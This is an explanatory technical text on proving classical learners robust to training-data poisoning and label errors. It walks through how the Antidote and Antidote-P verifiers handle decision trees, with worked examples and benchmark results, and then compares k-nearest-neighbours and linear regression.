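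The difficulty of verification does little to protect a defender, because an attacker needs only one harmful training set, not the worst one. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proves that efficient attacks exist under broad conditions. If a learner already has a constant chance of misclassifying an input, a polynomial-time attacker can bring that chance close to 1 by replacing on the order of √m of the m training examples with other correctly labeled examples. For a million training examples, that is on the order of a thousand replacements.

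### Soundness, completeness and speed

If a verification problem is NP-hard, no method can be sound, complete and fast on every instance unless P = NP. No one has proved this limit for greedy trees or gradient training, but in practice existing tools for them also have to give up soundness, completeness or speed.

Exact methods are slow. With a one-hour limit, the 2026 method by Sosnin and colleagues could prove that it had found the worst label flips for a linear classifier with 100 training examples for up to five flips, but not for six. The method includes a search that retrains the model on many candidate training sets in parallel. With up to about four flips, this search can check every possible set (about 4.1 million for 100 examples), so brute force is still useful at this scale.

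Over-approximations give up completeness, and *Abstract Gradient Training* offers several levels of precision. The fastest option keeps a separate interval for each weight. A more precise one uses polytopes, which can represent dependencies between weights, but it requires solving a set of convex optimisation problems at every training step. The most precise option describes the possible weights with mixed-integer constraints, which makes the optimisation problems at each step NP-hard. All three are sound, so the extra computation reduces the number of "unknown" answers without making the certificates more reliable.

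Heuristic attacks such as greedy search are fast, but as certifiers they are unsound.

A verifier can also use an exact solver's partial results. As it runs, the solver tracks the most damaging attack found so far and a proven upper limit on the damage any attack could do. With six or more flips, the worst attack found after an hour still did less damage than the limit, but the limit was a valid certificate.

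## How can a decision-tree learner be verified without retraining it on every dataset?

A decision-tree learner judges each question only by how many examples of each class fall on either side. This speeds up the Timber attack, and it also helps a verifier. If an attacker contributed at most two examples, each count is off by at most two. Antidote, a tool by Drews and colleagues, therefore runs the learner once on ranges of counts instead of once on every possible training set. If all counts within the ranges lead to the same class, the prediction is robust.

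### How the learner builds a tree

Antidote verifies a simple version of standard algorithms such as CART. The learner starts with the whole training set, tries every available question, keeps the one that separates the classes best, and divides the examples by their answers. It repeats this on each part until the part contains only one class or the tree reaches its maximum depth. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it never looks ahead or changes an earlier question.

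To measure how mixed a group of examples is, the learner uses Gini impurity. If pᵢ is the share of the group that belongs to class i, the impurity is

ent(T) = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + pₖ(1 − pₖ)

This is 0 for a group with a single class and 0.5 for an even mix of two. The score of a question φ adds up the impurities of the two groups it creates, each multiplied by the group's size:

score(T, φ) = |T_φ| · ent(T_φ) + |T_¬φ| · ent(T_¬φ)

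T_φ contains the examples that answer yes and T_¬φ those that answer no. The lowest score wins.

The 13 numbers from the earlier example are 0 to 4 and 7 to 14. The numbers 0, 4 and 11 to 14 are black and the rest are white. With two classes, a group of w white and b black points adds 2wb/(w + b) to the score. The question x ≤ 10 puts seven white and two black points on the left, which adds 28/9, and four black points on the right, which add nothing. Its score is about 3.1. The next best question, x ≤ 11, moves one more black point to the left and scores 4.2. (The paper gives about 3.2 for this question, but its own formula gives 4.2. The winner is the same.)

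### Following a single path

A tree may have many branches, but an input x travels down only one of them. Drews and colleagues therefore rewrite the learner so that it takes x as well as the training set and builds only the path that x will follow. It repeats these steps up to d times, where d is the maximum depth:

1. If all remaining examples have the same class, stop.
2. Find the question with the lowest score. If no question divides the remaining examples, stop.
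3. Discard every example whose answer differs from x's.

At the end, the learner returns the most common class among the remaining examples. For the input 5 and a depth of one, these are the nine points up to 10, so it returns white.

Building only the path that an input follows gives the same prediction as building the full tree, because the question chosen at each point depends only on the examples that reach it. The path is much easier to verify because it can be summarised by the examples remaining at its end, whereas describing every tree that could result from poisoned data would be complicated. Different training sets may lead to different questions without causing a problem, as long as the final class is the same. However, each new input needs its own run.

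### Running the learner on a description

Antidote is based on abstract interpretation, a method for analysing computer programs that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The method runs a program on a description of many inputs at once. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds one turns the description "between 3 and 5" into "between 7 and 11", so one run covers infinitely many inputs.

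*Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to linear models and sets out its general requirements. An abstraction function turns a set of possibilities into a description, and a concretisation function turns a description back into the set it stands for. That set must contain all the original possibilities, though it may contain others. Each operation of the program also needs an abstract version, whose result must cover everything the original operation could produce. If each operation meets this requirement, any sequence of them does too, so it is enough to check them one at a time.

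Antidote describes training sets with a pair ⟨T, n⟩, made up of a list of examples and a number. The pair stands for every subset of T with at most n elements missing:

γ(⟨T, n⟩) = {T' ⊆ T : |T \ T'| ≤ n}

Here γ is the concretisation function. At the start, T is the observed training set and n is the poisoning budget, so the pair describes the perturbation set of the insertion model exactly. For the 13 numbers and a budget of two, the pair represents all 92 training sets. A larger budget adds more training sets to the perturbation set but changes only n in the pair.

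### Filtering and class shares

The simplest operation is step 3, which discards examples. If x answers yes to φ, the abstract version is

⟨T, n⟩ ↓ φ = ⟨T_φ, min(n, |T_φ|)⟩

In the example, x ≤ 10 leaves nine points, up to two of which may be missing. This limit, n, usually stays the same because all the missing points might be on this side. It drops only if fewer than n points remain.

Next, Antidote needs the range of possible shares for each class. One way is to work out a range for the number of examples in the class and another for the total, and divide. Let cᵢ be the number of examples of class i in T. Then the range is

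[max(0, cᵢ − n), cᵢ] / [|T| − n, |T|]

With seven white and two black points and n = 2, the white count is between 5 and 7 and the total is between 7 and 9. The white count is 5 only if two white points are missing, which makes the total 7, so the lowest possible white fraction is 5/7. Ordinary interval division gives a lower bound of 5/9 because it treats the two counts as unrelated and divides the smallest white count by the largest total.

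Drews and colleagues avoid the problem in their implementation by looking at the extreme cases directly. They give each white point the value 1 and each black point 0, so the white share is the average. The lowest average of any seven points is 5/7 and the highest is 1. The white share is therefore in [5/7, 1] and the black share in [0, 2/7].

The better bound can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose up to four of the nine points may be missing. Interval division gives a white share of at least 3/9 and a black share of at most 2/5, which does not rule out a win for black. The direct calculation gives at least 3/5 for white and at most 2/5 for black, so white wins in every case.

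### Which questions might be best?

Different training sets can have different best questions, so Antidote keeps every question that might be best for at least one of them. It calculates a range for each question's score by applying interval arithmetic to the formula above. It then finds the smallest upper bound among these ranges and keeps every question whose lower bound is at or below it.

This rule never discards a question that the learner could choose. Let φ be the best question for some training set T', and let ψ be the question whose range has the lowest upper end. On T', φ's score is at most ψ's score, which is at most the upper end of ψ's range. The range for φ must therefore start at or below that upper end, so Antidote keeps φ.

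For this argument to work, ψ must divide every training set in the description. The question x ≤ 12 has only 13 and 14 on its right. With a budget of two, both might be missing, and then the learner couldn't choose x ≤ 12. Antidote therefore ignores such questions when it sets the cut-off, although it may still keep them as candidates. If no question divides every training set, Antidote keeps every question that divides at least one, and also allows for the learner stopping.

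The learner also stops when only one class is left, so Antidote checks whether removing at most n examples could leave a single class. Among the nine points up to 10, removing 0 and 4 would use up the budget of two and leave only white points. The description for this case is the seven white points with none missing. An all-black group would require removing seven points, so Antidote rules it out. It also continues with the original description, in case both classes are still present.

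### The theorem and the final test

The soundness theorem covers every ordinary run that the abstract run replaces. When the ordinary learner runs on any training set T' in ⟨T, n⟩ for the input x, the examples that remain at the end are one of the sets that Antidote's final description represents. The proof shows that each operation in the abstract run covers all its possible results, then combines the operations.

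Antidote therefore uses the final description to calculate the range of possible shares for each class, and returns "robust" if one class's lower bound is strictly higher than every other class's upper bound. In the example, white has at least 5/7 and black at most 2/7, so every training set that produces this description leads to a prediction of white.

### What the example leaves out

This calculation takes the question x ≤ 10 as given. It is a best question for all 92 training sets, but Antidote's score ranges, computed from the paper's formulas with the better class shares, are too wide to show this. The table gives four of the questions for a budget of two.

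| Question | Score with no points missing | True range of scores | Antidote's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 10 | 3.11 | 0 to 3.11 | 0 to 5.14 |
| x ≤ 11 | 4.20 | 1.75 to 4.20 | 1.25 to 6.56 |
| x ≤ 9 | 4.60 | 1.60 to 4.60 | 0 to 8.67 |
| x ≤ 4 | 6.40 | 4.00 to 6.40 | 1.33 to 13.78 |

The lowest upper end is 5.14. All four ranges start below it, as do those of the other eight possible splits, so Antidote keeps all 12 splits. One of them is x ≤ 4, which sends the input 5 to the right, where there are four white and four black points. Neither class is sure to win there, so Antidote would return "unknown", as it would with a budget of one.

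In the true ranges, x ≤ 4 can never win, since it always scores at least 4.00 and x ≤ 10 scores at most 3.11. Antidote can't rule out x ≤ 4 because interval arithmetic combines values that can't occur together. Its upper end for x ≤ 10 is 9 × (2/7 + 2/7). The 9 is the number of points on the left when none are missing, while 2/7 is the largest black share, which occurs when two white points are missing. The calculation also multiplies 2/7 by the largest white share, 1, although the two shares must add up to 1. For x ≤ 4, the lower end of 1.33 is calculated as if two points were missing on each side, or four in total.

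Even exact score ranges would not solve the problem completely, because the ranges for x ≤ 9 and x ≤ 11 would still overlap with the range for x ≤ 10. The lowest scores for x ≤ 9 and x ≤ 11 come from training sets in which x ≤ 10 also scores low. To rule out those two questions, a verifier would have to compare their scores with that of x ≤ 10 on the same training set.

The example is unusually hard for its size, because two points are 15% of the data. With 100 examples at each of the 13 values and the same budget of two, the range for x ≤ 10 would be about 308 to 312.5, and every other question's range would start at 416 or higher. Antidote would therefore keep only x ≤ 10, find a white share of at least 77%, and prove that the prediction is robust. The method works best when the attacker controls a small fraction of the data and one question is clearly better than the rest.

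### Merging the possible paths

When more than one question survives, the input may end up with different groups of examples. The basic version of Antidote merges these groups into one description, using an operation called a join:

⟨T₁, n₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨T₂, n₂⟩ = ⟨T₁ ∪ T₂, n'⟩, where n' = max(|T₁ \ T₂| + n₂, |T₂ \ T₁| + n₁)

The new list has to contain every example in T₁ or T₂. Recovering T₁ from it requires removing the examples that occur only in T₂, and up to n₁ more may be missing. The same applies to T₂ with the roles reversed, and n' is large enough for either case.

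Joining nearly identical groups loses little precision. For example, joining ⟨{a, b}, 2⟩ with ⟨{a, b, c}, 2⟩ gives ⟨{a, b, c}, 3⟩. If the groups have little in common, n' can become very large. Drews and colleagues illustrate this with the nine points up to 10, a budget of one and the input 4. They assume that the two questions x ≤ 3 and x ≤ 4 have survived, without checking whether Antidote would keep them.

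The input satisfies x ≤ 4, which leaves the points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. It does not satisfy x ≤ 3, which leaves 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Each group has five points, with at most one missing. They share only the point 4, so each has four points that the other lacks. The join contains all nine points, and n', the maximum number that may be missing from it, is 4 + 1 = 5.

Before the join, there were 12 possible training sets, six for each question. The joined description covers 382, most of which, such as {0, 1, 7, 8}, mix points from both groups in a way that neither question could produce. The description is still sound because it includes the 12 real possibilities. But it allows up to five of the nine points to be missing, and the remaining four could be two white and two black, so Antidote can't determine which class wins.

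### Keeping the paths apart

Drews and colleagues call their basic version, which keeps a single description, "Box". They also offer a more precise version, the disjunctive domain, which keeps a list of descriptions instead of merging them. A join then combines two lists. Antidote applies every later operation to each description and returns "robust" only if the same class wins in all of them.

Suppose two questions lead to groups with no examples in common, each with ten white and four black points and at most one missing. Each group is safe on its own, since at least nine white points remain against at most four black ones. Joining them gives 20 white and eight black points, of which up to 15 may be missing. That could leave five white points against eight black ones, so the basic version fails.

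For two such groups with w white and b black points each, the disjunctive version can prove that white remains the majority if w > b + n, while the basic version needs w > 3b + n. When n is small, white points must therefore make up more than about three quarters of each group for the basic version, compared with about half for the disjunctive version.

The disjunctive version is never less precise, but it must store and process many more descriptions. If five questions survive at each step, one description becomes five after the first step, 25 after the second and 625 after the fourth. In a 2023 version of the paper, Drews and colleagues note that this growth can be exponential in larger trees.

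Keeping the paths apart also doesn't help with loose score ranges. In the 13-point example, the disjunctive version would still keep x ≤ 4 as a possibility and return "unknown" for the input 5. The proof for the input 4 would also fail, but because of a real tie, not loose ranges. The group for x ≤ 4 has three white and two black points, so if one white point is missing, two of each remain.

### Thresholds that depend on the data

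So far the list of possible questions has been fixed in advance. That is realistic for yes-or-no features, such as whether a pixel is black. But for real-valued features, the learner usually takes its thresholds from the training data, by sorting the values and using the midpoint between each pair of neighbours. In the example, the neighbours 4 and 7 give the question x ≤ 5.5.

Removing examples can therefore change the thresholds in the candidate questions. Without the point 4, the neighbours are 3 and 7 and the threshold is 5. If 3 is also removed, the threshold drops to 4.5, which sends the input 5 to the other side. A verifier has to consider every pair of values that could become neighbours after up to n removals. With 13 values, there are 12 such pairs if no examples are removed and 33 if up to two can be. In the worst case there are roughly (n + 1)|T| candidate questions, or about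 11,000 for a feature with 1,000 different values and a budget of ten removals.

Antidote keeps the list short by using questions with imprecise thresholds. For each pair of neighbouring values a and b in the original data, one question covers every threshold from a up to, but not including, b. Any threshold the learner could use after removals falls into one of these ranges, so the number of questions no longer grows with n.

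The answer to such a question is "yes" if the input is at most a, "no" if it is at least b, and "maybe" if it lies in between. After a "maybe", Antidote has to follow both branches. The input 5 lies between 4 and 7, so Antidote must do this whenever it keeps the question with a = 4 and b = 7. The shorter list therefore makes the analysis even less precise.

### Label flips and added examples

The pair ⟨T, n⟩ covers only missing examples. In *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) extend the method to label flips and to examples that someone could add to the observed data. They consider biased data as well as attacks, such as company records that might contain unfair job evaluations or lack data about some group of people.

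Most of the procedure stays the same, but the ranges for the class shares change. If up to l labels may be wrong, the total is fixed and the share of class i is between

(cᵢ − min(l, cᵢ)) / |T| and (cᵢ + min(l, |T| − cᵢ)) / |T|

If up to m examples may be added, class i's share is between cᵢ/(|T| + m) and (cᵢ + m)/(|T| + m). It is lowest when m examples are added and all belong to other classes, and highest when all m belong to class i.

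For the seven white and two black points, two label flips could reduce the white share to 5/9, and two added points could reduce it to 7/11. White remains the majority in both cases, again taking the split x ≤ 10 as given, but a third label flip could change the result.

Real-valued features allow infinitely many possible additions, but this doesn't complicate the class shares, which depend only on the number of added examples and their classes. The filtering step must change so that, after each question, the method considers only additions that would give the same answer as x.

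Meyer and colleagues also allow combinations, such as up to n removals together with up to n additions, which covers arbitrary substitution of n examples. A user can also restrict the changes to one group, for example by assuming that only women's evaluations may be wrong. This leaves fewer possible training sets and narrows the ranges, but the proof then applies only if the errors are confined to that group.

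### Descriptions for other learners

Counts are a natural way to describe training sets for a decision-tree learner. A learner that adjusts numerical weights needs a different description, and a separate interval for each weight doesn't capture how the weights depend on one another.

Zhu and colleagues use zonotopes, which keep part of this information. A zonotope represents each uncertain quantity as a fixed value plus multiples of symbols that each range from −1 to 1. Quantities that share a symbol vary together. In the earlier example of a weight w between 1 and 2 that shrinks by 10%, interval arithmetic gave 0.8 to 1.9. A zonotope represents w as 1.5 + 0.5ε, so the result is 1.35 + 0.45ε, which gives the true range of 0.9 to 1.8.

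Exactness is harder to maintain when the training data is uncertain too, because gradient descent then multiplies unknowns by unknowns and the resulting expressions grow exponentially with the number of steps. Zhu and colleagues replace these expressions with simpler zonotopes that contain all the same possibilities and some extra ones. In one of their examples, the extra possibilities accumulated and the description kept growing, even though a bounded description of all the possible models existed. They solved this for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, by choosing a simplification for which the description converges.

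## Why does the verification of decision trees stop at shallow trees and small datasets?

Antidote replaces an enormous number of retrainings with a single run on a description of the possible training sets, but that run can become too large. Each extra level of the tree gives Antidote more descriptions to follow, each covering fewer examples, so a proof takes longer and is less likely to succeed.

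### Antidote's results

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on five datasets with 120 to 13,007 training examples and on trees of depth 1 to 4. Each run could use up to one hour and 160 GB of memory. The two largest datasets contain the same images of handwritten ones and sevens, one in greyscale and the other with every pixel rounded to black or white. They tried to certify 100 test images from each.

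For one image of a seven, Antidote took 90 seconds to prove that the prediction holds even if an attacker contributed 192 of the training images. On the greyscale images, with trees of depth 2 and up to 64 training images contributed by an attacker, it proved 38 of the 100 predictions robust, in about 800 seconds each.

The effect of depth is clearest on the black-and-white images. These are the average times per image for the disjunctive version of Antidote, which keeps the possible paths separate, with a budget of 64.

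| Maximum depth | Average time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 seconds |
| 3 | 32 seconds |
| 4 | 933 seconds |

Adding a third level made the analysis 64 times slower, and adding a fourth made it another 29 times slower. If each further level multiplied the time by 30, a tree of depth 5 would take about eight hours per image and a tree of depth 10 about 20,000 years. Growth might slow in deeper trees because fewer examples remain to be split. But the one-hour limit cuts off the slowest runs, so the true average at depth 4 may be higher than 933 seconds.

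The basic version, which merges the paths, needs much less time and memory. At depth 3 it used 0.7 seconds and 150 MB per image, compared with 32 seconds and 1,650 MB for the disjunctive version. But it proved only 15 of the 100 predictions robust, while the disjunctive version proved 52. At depth 4 with a budget of 128, about 1% of the training set, the disjunctive version ran out of time on every image, and the basic version proved only one prediction robust.

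### Fewer examples behind each prediction

A deeper tree bases each prediction on fewer examples. If every question split the 13,007 digit images evenly, about 813 would reach each leaf at depth 4. A poisoning budget of 64 images is 0.5% of the dataset but 8% of such a leaf. At depth 10, a leaf would contain about 13 images, so the attacker could have forged all of them.

Some of this weakness comes from the decision trees themselves. An attacker who targets one input can concentrate all the changes on training examples that reach the same leaf. If a few changes reverse the majority in that leaf, even a perfect verifier could not certify the input.

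The rest comes from how Antidote tracks the budget. To change the question at the top of the tree, an attacker may have to use most of the budget on examples that never reach the input's leaf. Antidote accounts for the new question but still assumes the attacker has the full budget further down, so in a deep tree it can count the same budget many times.

### Real-valued features

A decision tree can split the data on a black-and-white pixel in only one way, but a pixel with 256 possible shades can have up to 255 thresholds, so the 784 pixels of a grey image could give the learner almost 200,000 splits to choose from. Neighbouring thresholds often divide the data in nearly the same way and have nearly the same score, so Antidote can rarely eliminate all but one of them.

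Verification takes much longer on grey images than on black-and-white ones. At depth 2 with a budget of 64, a black-and-white image took half a second and a grey one about 800 seconds. At depth 3, every run of the disjunctive version on the grey images timed out, even with a budget of 0.05%, or about six training images.

Rounding the pixels avoids most of this computation with little effect on accuracy here. Meyer and colleagues report about 97% accuracy for depth-2 trees on both the rounded and unrounded versions. On other data, rounding might discard information that the learner needs. The cut-offs for rounding must also be fixed in advance, since an attacker could influence cut-offs that depend on the training data.

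### Wrong labels and missing records

Meyer and her co-authors implemented their extension to label flips and added examples in a tool called Antidote-P, which uses the disjunctive version. Their main experiments cover three datasets: Adult Income (32,561 training records), COMPAS (4,629 records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend) and Drug Consumption (1,262 records). For each, they chose the smallest depth at which another level would improve accuracy by no more than 1%. This was depth 2 for Adult Income (83% accuracy) and depth 1 for COMPAS (64%) and Drug Consumption (76%).

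The table shows the percentage of test inputs that Antidote-P certified against label flips. The digit results are for the black-and-white images and trees of depth 2.

| Labels that may be wrong | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 | 95 | 88 | 70 | 63 | 38 |
| Drug Consumption | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 7.1 |
| COMPAS | 81.9 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
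| Adult Income | 95.8 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | out of memory | out of memory |

The same percentage is a very different number of labels in each dataset. One percent is 130 labels for the digits, 46 for COMPAS and 12 for Drug Consumption, where 0.05% is less than one record.

A tree of depth 1 can produce a sudden drop like the one for Drug Consumption, from 85.1% to 7.1%, because all inputs with the same answers to the surviving questions get the same verification result. One more surviving question, or a slightly wider range of class shares, can therefore make a large group of inputs lose certification at once.

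Meyer and her co-authors attribute the differences between datasets mainly to how well the classes separate. They measure this by dividing the score of the best first question by the number of examples, where 0.5 would mean an even mix of two classes on both sides. COMPAS scores worst, at 0.45, followed by Drug Consumption at 0.35 and Adult Income at 0.30. On COMPAS, even the best question hardly separates the classes, so a few wrong labels can change which question scores best or which class has the majority in a leaf.

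Missing records are easier to certify against than wrong labels, although there can be infinitely many ways to fill them in. With up to 0.4% of records missing, Antidote-P certified 60.9% of the Adult Income inputs, compared with 34.8% for the same share of wrong labels. Flipping a label takes an example away from one class and adds it to the other, so it shifts the balance between the classes twice as far as adding a record does.

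Narrower assumptions about which labels may be wrong also help. If only Black defendants' positive labels in COMPAS may be wrong, the share of inputs certified at a 1% budget rises from 3.0% to 24.2%. On Adult Income, assuming that only women's negative labels may be wrong allows the analysis to finish at a 1% budget and certify 25.8% of inputs.

### Where the memory goes

On Adult Income, certifying one input against 0.1% wrong labels took 0.6 seconds and 0.01 GB of memory. At 0.4% it took 810 seconds and 9.7 GB, and at 0.6% it took 5,200 seconds and 60 GB. Memory use almost tripled between 0.5% and 0.6%. If it grew by the same factor again, it would reach about 170 GB, well above the 96 GB available, which is consistent with the missing results at 0.7%.

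The number of distinct feature values limits verification more than the number of records does, because each value adds another possible split for the algorithm to check. Adult Income has about seven times as many records as COMPAS but more than 400 times as many distinct feature values (22,100 versus 53). On the other datasets, Antidote-P typically needed less than a tenth of a second per input.

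Long running times and failed proofs also tend to occur together. When many questions remain possible, Antidote-P has many paths to follow, and a single path with an uncertain majority prevents a certificate. On Adult Income, verification against 0.4% missing records took 77 seconds per input, about a tenth of the time for 0.4% wrong labels, and produced far more certificates.

More time and memory would therefore not solve the whole problem. Meyer and colleagues also tried deeper trees on the two smaller datasets, and most of the certificates disappeared:

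| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 0.1% | 71.5% | 51.5% | 34.0% |
| COMPAS, 0.5% | 9.3% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Drug Consumption, 0.1% | 94.5% | 83.8% | 8.5% |
| Drug Consumption, 0.5% | 85.1% | 27.5% | 0.5% |

For Drug Consumption, 0.1% is one or two labels, depending on rounding. There are 1,263 ways to flip at most one of 1,262 labels and about 800,000 ways to flip at most two. A computer can train a small tree for each of these and find exactly which test predictions change, whereas Antidote-P certifies 8.5% of predictions at depth 3. It seems unlikely that flipping one or two labels could change each of the other predictions, so most of the failures to certify are probably due to the approximation.

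### Neither certified nor broken

Meyer and her co-authors also looked for successful attacks on 100 test inputs from COMPAS. At each of four budgets, they made 10,000 random changes to the training labels, retrained the tree and checked whether any predictions changed.

With up to 0.5% of labels flipped, the search found counterexamples for four of the 100 inputs. Antidote-P certifies 9.3% at this budget, which leaves 86.7% undecided. At 1%, the search found counterexamples for 15 inputs and Antidote-P certified 3.0%, leaving 82% undecided. At 3%, the search found counterexamples for 32 inputs and Antidote-P certified none, so the undecided share fell to 68% only because more attacks succeeded.

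The search was weak because random flips partly cancel each other out, and it could try only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^62 ways to choose 23 of the 4,629 labels, the budget at 0.5%. Calzavara and colleagues left random flipping out of their comparison of attacks on forests because it performed poorly. A greedy search like Timber, aimed at a single input, would probably break more of the undecided cases, but nobody seems to have tried this on the same inputs.

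Differences between groups suggest that at least some of the missing certificates reflect real fragility. With 0.4% of labels flipped, Antidote-P certified 50.4% of White women in COMPAS, 38.8% of White men and no Black defendants. The random search at 3% found counterexamples for 50% of Black women and 37% of Black men, compared with 29% of White women and 27% of White men. The search covered only 100 people, so each group's figure is uncertain, but the pattern is consistent with the data, in which the best first split separates the classes better for White women than for Black defendants.

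### Later work on trees

No verifier published since Antidote-P appears to handle deeper trees grown by an ordinary learner. Much of the later research on verifying trees, including *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) and *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024), instead checks whether a change to the test input could alter the prediction of a tree that has already been trained. *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data* (2023) certifies a different kind of learner and lists random forests and boosted trees as future work.

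Vos, Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning*, obtain guarantees for single trees of depth 4 by changing the learner. Their method, PrivaTree, adds randomness to the choice of questions and to the labels of the leaves. As a result, adding or removing one training example can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number the user chooses. If an attacker adds or removes x examples, then

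expected accuracy after poisoning ≥ e^(−xε) × expected accuracy on clean data

This takes almost no computation at any depth, but the guarantee is often too weak to be useful. On MagicTelescope, a dataset with two equally common classes, a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right 50% of the time, and an ordinary tree of depth 4 is right 78% of the time. With ε = 0.1, PrivaTree is right 65% of the time, but its guaranteed accuracy falls to 24% if 0.1% of the data, about ten examples, is poisoned. With ε = 0.01, the guaranteed accuracy is 53%, but accuracy on clean data is only 59%.

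The bound also gets worse with more data if the poisoned share stays the same, because it depends on x, the number of poisoned examples. On Higgs, a much larger dataset, it is practically zero for both values of ε when 0.1% of the examples are poisoned. The bound is on average accuracy, so it does not certify any particular prediction.

Vos and his co-authors justify the new learner partly on the grounds that four poisoned examples are often enough to reduce Antidote's guarantees to zero at depth 4. This can't be true of all the datasets, since the basic version proved one digit image robust at depth 4 against 128 poisoned examples. But on the smallest dataset, four examples are more than 3% of the training data.

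### Compared with trees in ordinary use

Some people want trees small enough to read and check. Vos and colleagues limit their trees to depth 4, which allows at most 16 leaves, for this reason. On Adult Income, an ordinary tree of that depth reaches 84% accuracy, one percentage point more than the depth-2 tree that Antidote-P analysed. For such uses, existing verifiers can handle trees close to the ones people would choose anyway.

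Most trees are larger because the standard algorithm keeps adding questions as long as they separate the classes better, unless the user sets a limit. Calzavara and colleagues allowed depths of up to 25 when they tuned the forests they attacked. Depth is a bigger obstacle here than the number of records, since their largest training set had about 5,280 examples, far fewer than Adult Income has.

People seldom use single trees for classification, because forests and boosted trees, which may combine tens or hundreds of trees, predict better. One could try to certify a random forest by running the verifier Antidote on every tree, with all random choices fixed in advance. If more than half of the trees were certain to vote for the same class, the forest's prediction would be robust. But the same forged examples could affect every tree, so each of those trees would have to withstand all the forged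 examples the attacker is allowed. A forest of 100 trees would need at least 51 successful proofs for one input, and its trees are usually deeper than those Antidote can handle.

Boosted trees are even harder to verify because each tree learns to correct the errors of the trees before it. A single forged example can change the first tree and therefore its errors on thousands of clean examples. The second tree trains on those errors, so its training data may differ from the original for almost every example. Antidote cannot represent such a change because it describes a training set as a list of examples with at most n missing.

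## Are some other simple learners easier to certify?

One forged example can change the first split in a decision tree, and therefore every split below it. Other learners limit the effect of a single example, and for some of them, computing an exact certificate takes little more than sorting a list. The difficulty of certification often depends more on how the prediction uses the training data than on the amount of data.

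### Counting the neighbours' votes

The k-nearest-neighbours classifier finds the k training examples closest to an input and predicts their most common class. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, show that this built-in vote already provides a certificate. Replacing one training example changes at most one of the k neighbours. At worst, the winning class loses a vote and the runner-up gains one. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the prediction survives n replacements as long as

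a − n > b + n, or n < (a − b)/2

Suppose k is 11 and the nearest neighbours vote nine to two for white. After three replacements, white still wins by at least six to five. With four, an attacker can replace four white neighbours with copies of the input labelled black, so that black wins six to five. The true tolerance is therefore exactly three for both replacements and label flips, regardless of the training set's size.

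This count is too pessimistic for removals, which are what Antidote checks for decision trees. When a white neighbour is removed, the 12th-nearest example takes its place, and the verifier can look up that example's label. The most damaging choice is to remove n white examples from the nearest 11 + n. White then has nine votes minus the number of black examples among the n examples beyond the original 11, so it loses only when at least four of those are black. If the fourth black one is the 30th-nearest example overall, the prediction withstands 18 removals. Finding this number takes one sorted list of distances.

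A related classifier lets every example within a fixed radius vote. Removing one of these examples doesn't bring in another, so a nine-to-two majority survives any six removals, wherever the other examples lie.

On the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues obtained better guarantees from these classifiers than from the leading certified defences of the time, which have to train many models to get a vote. But a large budget requires a large k. The winner needs a lead of at least 385 votes to withstand 192 replacements, so k must be at least 385, and many of those neighbours may have little in common with the input.

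The argument also assumes that the attacker can't influence the distances. If the software rescales each feature using the training data, or measures distances with a network trained on that data, one forged example can change all the distances.

### When the data also determine k

Software often chooses k by cross-validation. It holds out part of the training data, predicts the held-out labels from the rest, and repeats this with other parts. It then keeps the k that gave the fewest errors. A forged example far from the input can therefore affect the prediction by changing k. Li, Wang and Wang raised this objection to earlier certificates.

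A sound verifier can treat the candidate values of k the way Antidote treats questions in a tree. It calculates a range for the number of errors each k could produce. Suppose k = 3 could produce between 5 and 14 errors, k = 5 between 8 and 13, and k = 11 between 17 and 22. The software can never choose 11, because k = 5 always produces fewer errors, but it might choose 3 or 5. If both values give the input the same predicted class under every allowed change to the neighbours, the prediction is robust.

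This takes more work than counting one vote, since the verifier has to examine the neighbours of every held-out example for every candidate k. It is also no longer exact, because one set of removals might change k and another might change the vote, even though no single set within the budget does both. Li, Wang and Wang therefore use a quick over-approximation to narrow the search, then test concrete training sets to check whether the remaining possible violations are real.

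### Linear regression with wrong labels

Ordinary least squares also allows an exact certificate if the attacker can change only the labels, which in regression are numbers. With the training features in a matrix X and the labels in a vector y, the prediction for an input x is

xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

Everything in front of y depends only on the features, so the prediction is a sum of the labels, each multiplied by a weight that the attacker can't change.

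If a model has one feature and no constant term, and is trained on examples at 1, 2 and 3, its prediction at 2 is (2y₁ + 4y₂ + 6y₃)/14. If one label may be wrong by up to 7, the worst case is an error in the third, which can move the prediction by 3. If two may be wrong, the worst case is errors in the second and third, which together can move it by 5. For any number of wrong labels, the verifier sorts the labels' weights by size and adds up the largest ones.

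In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023), Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni gave an exact analysis of how label errors affect linear models. As in their earlier extension of Antidote to biased data, they considered social bias and unreliable records as well as deliberate attacks. They found that many test predictions on real datasets could change under plausible assumptions about the errors. The demographic groups most affected varied with the researchers' assumptions about which labels might be wrong.

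### Linear regression with missing points

Removing examples is harder to analyse because it changes X as well as y. If β is the original vector of coefficients and S is the set of removed points, the new coefficients are

β − (XᵀX − X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹X_Sᵀr_S

where X_S contains the features of the removed points and r_S their residuals, the differences between their labels and the original predictions. If the matrix in brackets stayed the same, each point would have a separate effect, and the verifier could again sort and add. But every removal changes the matrix, so removed points can reinforce one another. For example, two extreme points close together may hold a regression line in place. Removing either one barely moves the line because the other still holds it, while removing both can reverse its slope.

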